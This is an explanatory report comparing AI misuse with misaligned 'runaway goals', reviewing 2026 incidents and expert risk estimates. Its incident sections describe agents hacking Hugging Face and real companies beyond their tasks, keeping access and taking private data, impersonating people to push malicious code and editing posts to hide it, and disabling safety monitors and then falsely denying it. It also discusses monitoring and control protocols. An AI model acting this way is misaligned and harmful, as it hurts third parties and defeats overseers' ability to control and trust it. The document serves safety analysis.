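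In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right, but METR found agents writing that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. A few agents considered telling a person, but none did.

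Some agents held back. At least one refused to join the attack. Another asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would be manipulation.

METR found that many agents risked failing their own tasks, or ending their own runs, to gather information for the other agents. This fits poorly with the runaway-goal argument's prediction that AI systems will protect themselves. Bostrom's version of the argument allows for an agent that gives up its existence for its goal, but these agents were giving up their own goals to help others. The human-like motives Amodei describes might explain this behavior. Training might also explain it, since one OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

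METR's other finding weakens the hope that AI systems will restrain one another. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Nearly all were copies of two models, which is the situation Amodei warned about.

METR's investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which weakens their evidence. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

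OpenAI accepted much of the blame. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered this a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 4 July, for example, the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the immediate problem and resumed them three days later.

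### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to their prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds such tests.

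The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on anyway. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but talked itself out of believing that it was on the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The newest model, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

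Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is a fair description of the research model but is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but in its more detailed account, Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

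A later, much larger review by Anthropic covered these three incidents and a fourth of the same kind, and found no others as severe. Irregular had built the tests in all four. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that models from Meta and Google also broke into real companies during tests by Irregular. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that several companies' models will attack real targets when a test is badly set up, but because all the tests came from Irregular, they are not independent evidence that AI systems tend to escape.

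### Fake identities in a British test

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a simulated attack by seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so the incident can't be attributed to an accidental connection.

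In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

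Here the agent directed its deception at a human, which METR had hardly seen at Hugging Face. The agent had no instructions for or against deception. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that the people were real.

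Anthropic later reviewed the case and, according to the Associated Press, found Mythos 5 very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. If the model was still acting on the belief that everything was simulated, that belief was very hard to correct.

### Incidents outside the hacking tests

By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their websites (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are going rogue*, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two further cases that the company rated critical but didn't discover or disclose for months.

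Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian summary, describes an agent that was looking for public information and ended up inside an organisation's internal system. It changed the system, kept its access after someone had reversed the changes, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and did not tell its evaluators. Another agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its first request. It repeatedly questioned in its notes whether this was ethical.

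A third agent knew that it was not allowed on the internet but found a way to connect. It kept improving this method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over. A goal of finishing the task can't easily explain this continued work.

NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that in October, during ordinary programming work, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and one then falsely denied it to a human programmer. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The agents might have been overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to avoid monitoring.

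### Rewarded cheating, poor security or unintended aims

In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who claim no special expertise in AI see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. In their account, the agents had learned tactics in training, where unnoticed cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, with the usual safeguards switched off.

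The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the term both for a model that obeys a request for a biological weapon and for one that disobeys its instructions. This objection is weaker if helping a malicious user is classed mainly as misuse, as it is in this report.

Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report and is far more worried about AI than the sceptics, proposes much the same cause. In a September essay, summarised by Financiarul, he suggests that OpenAI's graders had rewarded successful cheating because they failed to see it. According to the runaway-goal argument, unintended goals would arise in the same way, and the argument has never required a machine with volition.

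Other observers consider the incidents a serious change. AISI said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get. Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, which suggests a spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

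If poor security and strange test conditions are to blame, the behaviour should mostly disappear once tasks are solvable, networks are closed and the normal filters are on. Anthropic says its ordinary filters would have blocked what its models did. But the tasks in some of the British runs were solvable. The October incidents happened in everyday work, so the sceptics' claim that every prominent case came from tests designed to probe models' limits no longer holds.

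If agents have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, they should break rules mainly where doing so might improve their score, and hide it mainly from automatic graders. They should also behave better when developers stop rewarding cheating. Most of what happened at Hugging Face fits this explanation, although the agents' sacrifices for one another fit it less well.

If AI systems are acquiring lasting aims that nobody set, they can be expected to pursue those aims even when they are not being scored, deceive people as well as graders, and resist correction across many kinds of work. A few incidents may be signs of this, such as the agent that kept working after its task was over and the false denial to the programmer, but they are too few and too poorly understood to show that AI systems have such aims. The best explanation for most of the incidents so far is that the systems were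 rewarded for cheating, and the incidents reached real victims because security was weak.

### Classifying the incidents

Most of the main cases look like accidents in the broad sense, but they differ in whether the system could tell that it was doing something it wasn't allowed to do. The table shows this for each case, along with what people intended and the conditions that made the incident more likely.

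| Incident | Misuse: what people intended | Accident: could the system tell? | Structural: what shaped the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | To test hacking skill in isolation | Yes, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task | Impossible tasks, filters off, missed warnings |
| Opus 4.7 at Anthropic | To test hacking skill in a simulation | Yes, eventually, in all four runs | A testing company shared with competitors, no live monitoring |
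| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | The same | It considered the possibility and dismissed it | The same |
| Research model at Anthropic | The same | Not at first, and it stopped when it could | The same |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | To test hacking skill with internet access | Unclear | Some faulty prompts, filters off by common practice |
| Hospital-bed data | To have an agent complete a task | Probably, since a website had refused it and its notes questioned the ethics | An AI grader that did not reliably report violations |
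| October programming work | To get software written | Unclear | A gap in oversight that let some agents run unmonitored |

Nobody intended the harm in any of the table's cases, so none of them is misuse. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the Hugging Face attack and the Opus 4.7 runs are misalignment, because the systems knowingly did what their developers did not want. The research model's case was mostly a mistake, because its prompt had misinformed it. Mythos 5's software package is harder to classify, because Anthropic had given that model false information too, but the model had seen good evidence that the information was false.

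None of the incidents in the tests is purely structural, because a more careful developer or tester could have prevented each one. But the same pressures could lead to another incident. Companies need to know what their models can do without safeguards, so they switch the safeguards off, and AISI says that the settings it used had been common practice. Several companies also bought tests from the same supplier. One developer could fix its own tests without changing either of these practices.

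### When misuse and misalignment mix

None of these incidents resembles Shah and colleagues' mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person. At Hugging Face, the agents recruited other agents. In the British test, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate an honest volunteer, whose refusal was enough to stop it. A malicious accomplice would have had no reason to refuse, so a system that found one could get past a safeguard that worked in July.

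Misuse can also produce misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

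The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, paired with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly hostile, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. The apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered.

A criminal who retrained an open-weight model to plant security flaws might therefore get a system that also gave him dangerous advice. He would have misused the model deliberately without intending to make it more widely hostile. A developer with no bad intentions could run a similar risk if its training rewarded cheating and the cheating led to other bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues did not test that, and giving hostile answers to questions is very different from carrying out a hostile plan.

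### What the agents did not try to do

The full runaway-goal argument ends with a system that gains power and prevents people from taking it back. In the 2026 incidents, agents gained access to computers and sometimes kept it against their overseers' wishes, which matches some of what instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale. But they mostly used the access to answer a question or improve a score. When Hugging Face locked them out, some of the remaining agents assumed it was a technical fault and waited. Anthropic saw no attempt by its models to copy themselves elsewhere, and AISI saw no attempt by the agents to break out of the environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

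This is only mild reassurance about more capable systems. An agent whose task ends in a few days has little use for lasting power, whatever its goal, so these tests could hardly have shown whether it would seek such power on a longer one. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come before any catastrophe, but such failures could also occur without a catastrophe following. The strongest new evidence for his argument would be an agent that kept its access after its task ended, used it for something nobody had asked for, and resisted when people tried to revoke it.

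## Whether misuse is the more immediate danger

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe by either route. People have used it to steal data, and agents have broken into companies that nobody told them to attack, but neither is known to have caused mass death. Many people nevertheless call misuse the more immediate danger. They could mean at least five things by this:

- A catastrophe from misuse could happen sooner.
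- The argument for expecting one needs fewer assumptions.
- The evidence for it is better.
- It is more likely to happen in the end.
- It would do more harm.

Misuse could be the more immediate danger in one sense and not in others. A danger that arrives first may still be the less likely one over a lifetime, and a well-documented danger may never kill many people.

In August 2026, Noah Smith wrote that he was fairly calm about most AI risks but not about AI-enabled bioterrorism, next to which he considered cyberattacks a pinprick. He put the odds that such terrorism ends civilization at 10%, and the odds that it does enough damage to change the world at roughly 30%. The Breakthrough Journal essay also puts misuse first, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that talk of extinction has distracted people from the "far more obvious risks" of how humans will use AI tools.

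### Familiar dangers and familiar institutions

Everyone already knows that terrorists, criminals and hostile states exist. A minister who hears the misuse argument can call the police, the intelligence agencies or the public health service, where somebody will have dealt with a similar threat, but no profession has experience with a machine that resists correction.

The fit is especially good in biology. In a War on the Rocks article, a bioengineer rejects both the idea that AI will invent a virus that ends civilization and the idea that it adds nothing to what the best experts can do. The writer thinks the near-term threat resembles natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, so the most important defence is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. A government can build that defence whether or not it believes AI could pursue a runaway goal.

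People at competing AI companies can also agree that misuse is a danger. According to the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures from Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter that warned of biological weapons developed with AI and called for more safeguards.

These are good reasons to start work on misuse, but they don't show that misuse is the larger danger. In a comment under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Steven Byrnes complains that people new to the subject assume he is talking about someone who wants an AI system to kill everyone. They find that believable and regard a catastrophe nobody intends as "weird sci-fi stuff", even after he has told them 25 times that this is what he means. Another commenter, lc, calls it a natural misconception that the main risk comes from bad actors using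 AI for evil. In lc's view, the main risk is that nobody, including the bad actors, will be able to align the AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports AI experts' views on the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harm to society. Another thought the most pressing risk was evil corporations, not evil AI.

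Both complaints may be fair, since newcomers have heard different stories. But we can learn little about the size of a danger from whether it sounds like science fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, and he also described an invasion from Mars, which never happened.

### Which could happen sooner

A catastrophe from misuse could probably happen sooner than one from a runaway goal, because it requires a less capable AI system. A misused system only has to help a person who supplies the motive, does the physical work and keeps going when things go wrong, while a system with a runaway goal has to defeat the people trying to stop it. Anthropic has already concluded that one of its models reaches its threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons.

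It is less clear how much sooner misuse would become a danger. Smith set his story about the sixteen-year-old in 2029. If Amodei's forecast is even roughly right, AI will have overtaken Nobel Prize winners in most fields by then. The forecast is about ability, not disobedience, but we still can't safely assume that runaway goals will become a danger later than misuse, in another decade.

A disaster that has become possible may also take a long time to happen, because someone has to attempt it. Amodei doubts that attacks will begin as soon as they are widely possible. The War on the Rocks article gives another reason for delay, arguing that for now nobody could make and release an AI-designed virus without a skilled person to do the laboratory work. It predicts that automated laboratories will become more common only in the 2030s. Smith's teenager would have had to find a technician and deceive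 or recruit him. The need for laboratory skills is less reassuring when the attacker is a technician, since tens of thousands of people have those skills.

### Fewer assumptions

The arguments about misuse and runaway goals both depend on several premises, any of which could be false. People often raise this as an objection to the runaway-goal argument, but each argument can be written with five premises, so comparing the number of premises doesn't help determine which danger is more immediate.

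A sceptic has to accept less to believe that AI could help to kill a million people through deliberate misuse than through a runaway goal. He can check that some people have tried to kill on a mass scale and that open-weight models follow closed ones within months, though he can still doubt that AI supplies enough skill or that enough people would try. To accept the argument about runaway goals, he has to accept claims about systems more capable than any he has seen, and about what they would do in a position that no system has yet been in.

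The argument from misuse needs much stronger assumptions if the catastrophe in question is extinction. The weapon has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. Whoever uses it has to be willing to die along with everyone they care about, or be badly mistaken about what it will do. Every country's defences have to fail. Given these requirements, it is no longer obvious whether the misuse argument or the runaway-goal argument makes the stronger assumptions.

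The misuse argument doesn't require a machine to have aims of its own. The Breakthrough Journal essay is right that software need not be autonomous, "much less self aware, to do terrible damage", but the runaway-goal argument doesn't require self-awareness either. Doubts about machine consciousness are therefore no reason to prefer one account to the other. A better reason to prefer the misuse account is doubt about whether trained systems pursue any goal persistently, because a system that gives up when someone objects would not take over a country.

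### Better evidence

The evidence for misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, which is usually what worries people who fear millions of deaths from misuse. Criminals and spies have broken into real organisations with AI doing much of the work. In biology, the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners, and the suspicious users whom Anthropic found were scientists whose intentions it couldn't establish. People can easily let the cyberattacks make them more confident that misuse could cause a pandemic, without noticing that they are doing so.

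The evidence that AI systems act against instructions is now quite direct. The incidents of 2026 involved existing models and affected real companies. However, they mostly seem to have happened because the models had been rewarded for cheating, not because they had a lasting goal. For both misuse and a runaway goal, there is evidence for the early steps towards catastrophe but almost none for the last ones.

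Misuse will probably remain the better-studied danger even if it is the smaller one. Researchers can give beginners a model and a harmless laboratory task and count how many succeed. They can't put a model in a position to take over a country to see whether it does, and a model that detects it is in a simulation may behave differently. So the lack of equally good evidence about runaway goals is only a weak reason to think them unlikely.

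### Sooner is not the same as more likely

The more immediate danger can be the less likely one over a longer period, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose misuse has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, starting now. A runaway goal can't cause one for the first five years, because no system is capable enough, but has a 1% chance each year after that. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, from misuse and 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, from a runaway goal.

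| Years from now | Chance of a catastrophe from misuse by then | Chance of one from a runaway goal by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 14.0% |

Two people who agree about all the facts should still worry about different dangers if they are planning over different periods. Someone planning for the next five years should worry only about misuse, while someone planning for a newborn child's lifetime should worry more about a runaway goal.

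The result depends on how the yearly risks change. If cleaner indoor air and screening of DNA orders cut the misuse rate to 0.1% after ten years, the total for misuse would be about 5.8%. If dangerous skills spread faster than defences and the rate doubled to 1%, the total would be about 14%, the same as for the runaway goal. Nobody knows the real rates well enough to say which total is larger.

The more immediate danger is not necessarily the one to work on first. If governments could set up DNA screening in a year but researchers needed ten years to learn how to control a very capable system, the work on control would already be late, even though the danger it addresses would come second.

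### If nobody can control the system

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that misuse is the more immediate danger. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. It doesn't matter whether the builder is a terrorist, an elected government or a careful company, because none of them could make the system do what they want. Anyone who wants to misuse a system first needs it to obey them. Bensinger gave much the same reason for calling the failed dictator's disaster an accident.

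Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction from superintelligent AI range from under 1% to over 90%, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists Yudkowsky and Soares among those who give high estimates. It explains that Yudkowsky thinks humanity's response is inadequate in so many ways that fixing any one of them would do little good. On that view, keeping AI away from terrorists would hardly change the outcome.

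Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about superintelligence, however, and the man in the disease story only needed a chatbot that knew more biology than he did. He had no trouble controlling it. Their argument bears on which danger is larger, but even if they are right, people could misuse weaker systems to kill millions before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Misuse becomes more important if researchers do learn to control a superintelligence, because whoever owns it could use it to do far more damage than anyone can today. Bensinger considers global totalitarianism a small but real risk in a world that has solved the alignment problem. He thinks it more likely that developers too sure of their own moral views would damage humanity's long-term prospects without going as far as totalitarianism. So the more optimistic someone is about alignment research, the larger the share of the remaining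 risk they should attribute to people.

### What experts have estimated

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

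The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by both.

| Risk | Catastrophic by 2030, no new measures | Catastrophic by 2030, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

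Misuse comes out ahead of a runaway goal, by about four points without new measures and three with them. This compares the row for weapons and cyberattacks, which are misuse, with the bottom row, which is the nearest thing to a runaway goal. Saeri and colleagues explain that "dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so that figure supports neither account, and the top two rows can't be used to compare them.

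That lead is too small to rely on. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from different groups. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. The misuse figure may also include many disasters that are nothing like the disease story, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic.

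The five-year limit matters too, because in the invented example a survey of the first five years would have found no risk from a runaway goal, even though that was the more likely danger over 20 years. The experts gave such goals a substantial chance even by 2030, and that was before the incidents of 2026.

The experts also expected pragmatic measures to reduce both risks by nearly half, which offers little support for the hope that existing institutions make misuse much easier to deal with. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have had different measures in mind, so this isn't strong evidence that the two risks are equally easy to reduce.

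The estimates are so high overall that they are hard to believe. Even with pragmatic measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

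The order is different in older estimates, which concern extinction or existential catastrophe. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and put the chance of one in the next 100 years at one in six, or about 17%. Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review that unaligned AI accounted for about ten of those percentage points and engineered pandemics for another three.

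Ord's categories don't match the two accounts, so the threefold gap between his figures doesn't directly compare a runaway goal with misuse. People could engineer a pandemic without AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post from 2020, points out that "unaligned AI" might or might not include systems that faithfully obey a malicious person. Ord said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, they would swap places.

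In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of different causes. The median estimates for deliberate misuse and for a war that AI had made worse were both between 10% and 12.5%. The median combined estimate for the three scenarios in which misaligned systems took control was 50%. The researchers disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own answers, rating it at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

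The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers reported its results in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the current generation of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues report that its forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below their own experts' figures. Part of the difference arises because one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, while Saeri and colleagues required one million.

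A single figure for extinction from AI can't show which route is more likely. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in another survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Both points are reasonable, but comparing misuse with a runaway goal requires a survey that specifies the mechanism. Carlsmith's estimate specifies one but leaves out misuse, so it can't provide the comparison either.

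Taken together, the estimates put misuse slightly ahead of runaway goals as a likely cause of catastrophe in the next few years. They put runaway goals ahead, by a wider margin, as a likely cause of existential catastrophe over a longer period. The estimates are only opinions, mostly from people who were already interested in these risks.

### Mass death and extinction

The two million deaths in the disease story would be about one person in 4,000. COVID-19 killed several times as many, and the world's population kept growing. A disease that killed 200 million people would be among the worst events in history and would still leave more than 97% of humanity alive.

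Epidemics tend to be limited because frightened people stay at home, governments close borders, some of the infected recover and become immune, and some communities are too isolated for the disease to reach. A virus can mutate, but it can't look for another way onto an island that has closed its harbour, and whoever released it may be dead or in prison by then.

Smith's story is meant to be far worse. Five deadly viruses spread before anyone has symptoms, and only about a tenth of humanity survives. He thinks the survivors would be too few to sustain civilization and would be back in the Neolithic within months. But a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about as many as were alive in 1750. They would have lost most of their engineers and doctors, and many more might starve. They would still have books, tools and crops that Neolithic farmers lacked, though, so it is hard to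 be confident that their descendants would never recover.

Smith points to the Americas, where diseases from Europe and Africa are thought to have killed perhaps 90% of the population. This shows that disease can devastate whole societies. But human opponents made recovery far harder by conquering those societies, forcing people to work and taking their land, often while the epidemics were still going on.

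A capable AI system with a runaway goal could be an opponent of that kind. If survivors threatened its control, it would have a reason to find them, and if one method failed, it could try another. It could also stop people from rebuilding. Even if the system killed no one else, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently lost the power to decide its own future. This is the main reason to think the worst outcomes of a runaway goal are worse than those of a single terrorist attack.

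Misuse can also leave survivors facing a persistent opponent. An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives the example of people using an aligned AI system to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction. A dictator with obedient AI systems could hunt his opponents for decades and leave the systems to his heirs. But a runaway system might do one terrible thing before people switch it off. A catastrophe's severity depends more on whether something keeps working against the survivors than on whether a person intended the harm.

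The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It describes a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads, though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The study did consider it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay questions why an AI system able to secretly take over enough industry to do this couldn't make more warheads instead.

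Nobody should dismiss a danger because it would kill only a billion people. But extinction could deserve attention even if it is very unlikely. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, four times as many as a disaster that was certain to kill two million, and this leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The calculation is weak because we have no evidence to show whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the expected toll falls to 800,000.

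## What each account implies for safeguards, access and law

A developer can choose safeguards without settling which danger is larger, but it needs to know which danger each safeguard addresses. Some measures help against both malicious users and runaway goals, while others reduce one danger and increase the other.

### One model from training to release

Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind plans to guard against both deliberate misuse and runaway goals when training a new frontier model.

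| Stage | Against misuse | Against a runaway goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests | Reward the intended behaviour, in many kinds of situation |
| Testing | Check whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, then attack its safeguards | Check whether the model could cause severe harm if it tried, and whether monitors would catch it |
| Use inside the company | Protect the weights from thieves | Limit the model's permissions and record what it does |
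| Release | Vet users and watch for suspicious requests | Watch the model's actions, whoever is using it |
| After release | Strengthen society's defences | Strengthen the same defences |

During training, the company teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers have not yet found a good way to do this, and that removal might take out too much useful knowledge.

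Refusals don't help when training has given the model the wrong goal. To prevent that, the company has to reward the right behaviour, which becomes difficult once the model is better at the work than the people judging it. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. In the grid story, a copy rewarded for finding flaws might have told the engineers about the hidden faults. The method could fail if the copies cooperated, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The company also has to search for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those. In the coin experiment, that would have meant moving the coin during training.

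Before release, testers check whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, they try to get past its safeguards. Shah and colleagues give these testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do. To test the safeguards against misalignment, testers train or prompt the model to attempt something harmful and see whether the company's monitoring stops it. This test is useful even if nobody can tell what the model's goal is.

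Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model much like an "untrusted insider", an employee who might be working for someone else. The model gets only the permissions it needs and runs in an isolated environment that records its actions. An automatic monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. But if the company trained the model to avoid triggering the monitor, the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

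Several of these measures protect against both deliberate misuse and a runaway goal. Good security around a model's weights stops a thief from copying them out and makes it harder for the model to do so itself. Clean indoor air slows a disease whether a terrorist or an AI system released it. A model too weak to cause severe harm is safe on both accounts, although Shah and colleagues expect that developers may soon be unable to argue that their models are this weak.

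Monitoring also helps against both misuse and runaway goals, but the company has to look for different things in each case. A filter that checks customers' questions for dangerous biology would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer had asked for it. Vetting would not have helped either, since the people running the agents were OpenAI's own staff.

### Dangerous before release

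A company that worries mainly about misuse can treat release as the decisive moment, and keep a model that is too dangerous from the public or offer it only to selected customers. But by then the company has usually been using the model itself for some time, often to write software for its own systems.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't protect its own developer from it. Several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports another from September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

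The limits on a model's permissions therefore have to work inside the company, and outsiders have reason to check them. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

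### Obedience helps the wrong people too

The AI's obedience made the disaster in the disease story possible, although obedience would have prevented the one in the grid story. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict for future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Anyone who wanted to use such a system to take over a country would need it to carry out a long plan reliably, so research that makes AI controllable also helps would-be dictators.

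The conflict depends on whom a system is aligned with. A system that serves whoever is using it will help a terrorist, while one that serves everyone whose interests matter morally will refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the second kind is possible in principle, but they doubt that it would stay that way in practice, because the techniques that give a model good aims can also give it bad ones. They note that the researchers who introduced one such technique, training a model on feedback from an AI system, acknowledged that it could make it easier to "train pernicious systems".

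How much someone can change a model's behavior depends on their access to it. An ordinary customer can only try to trick it with words. Some customers can also retrain it through the developer's service. The developer, anyone who has stolen the weights, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change almost everything about the model.

A very capable system might defend itself against misuse if its developers had given it that goal. But if it resists changes to its goals, nobody can repair it when its developers have made a mistake. Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct them, but the wrong person could also replace a corrigible system's goals.

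Letting only some people correct a system would solve part of this problem. A company could build a model that refuses a customer's request for a weapon but accepts changes that several senior employees have approved. This would protect against the man in the disease story, as long as nobody bypassed the model's refusals or stole its weights. It would not protect against misuse by those employees, so somebody outside the company would have to oversee them.

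Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. One is robustness research, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, though a perfectly stable model with a bad goal would be harder to correct. Another is to give systems limited goals, because a system whose goal is to "have fun tonight" has less use for enormous power than one whose goal is to "maximize pleasure".

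They have more confidence in social measures, such as outside risk assessments, legal liability and less competition between developers. An outside risk assessment doesn't make a model more useful to a criminal. They admit that their argument about technical methods is speculative and that they examined only a few methods.

### Keeping dangerous tools in few hands

If a company offers a dangerous model only to vetted customers, it keeps the unrestricted version for itself. That exclusive access matters little when the model is a chatbot that knows some virology, but a great deal when the model is capable enough for an AI-enabled coup, because nobody else would have a comparable system to resist one with.

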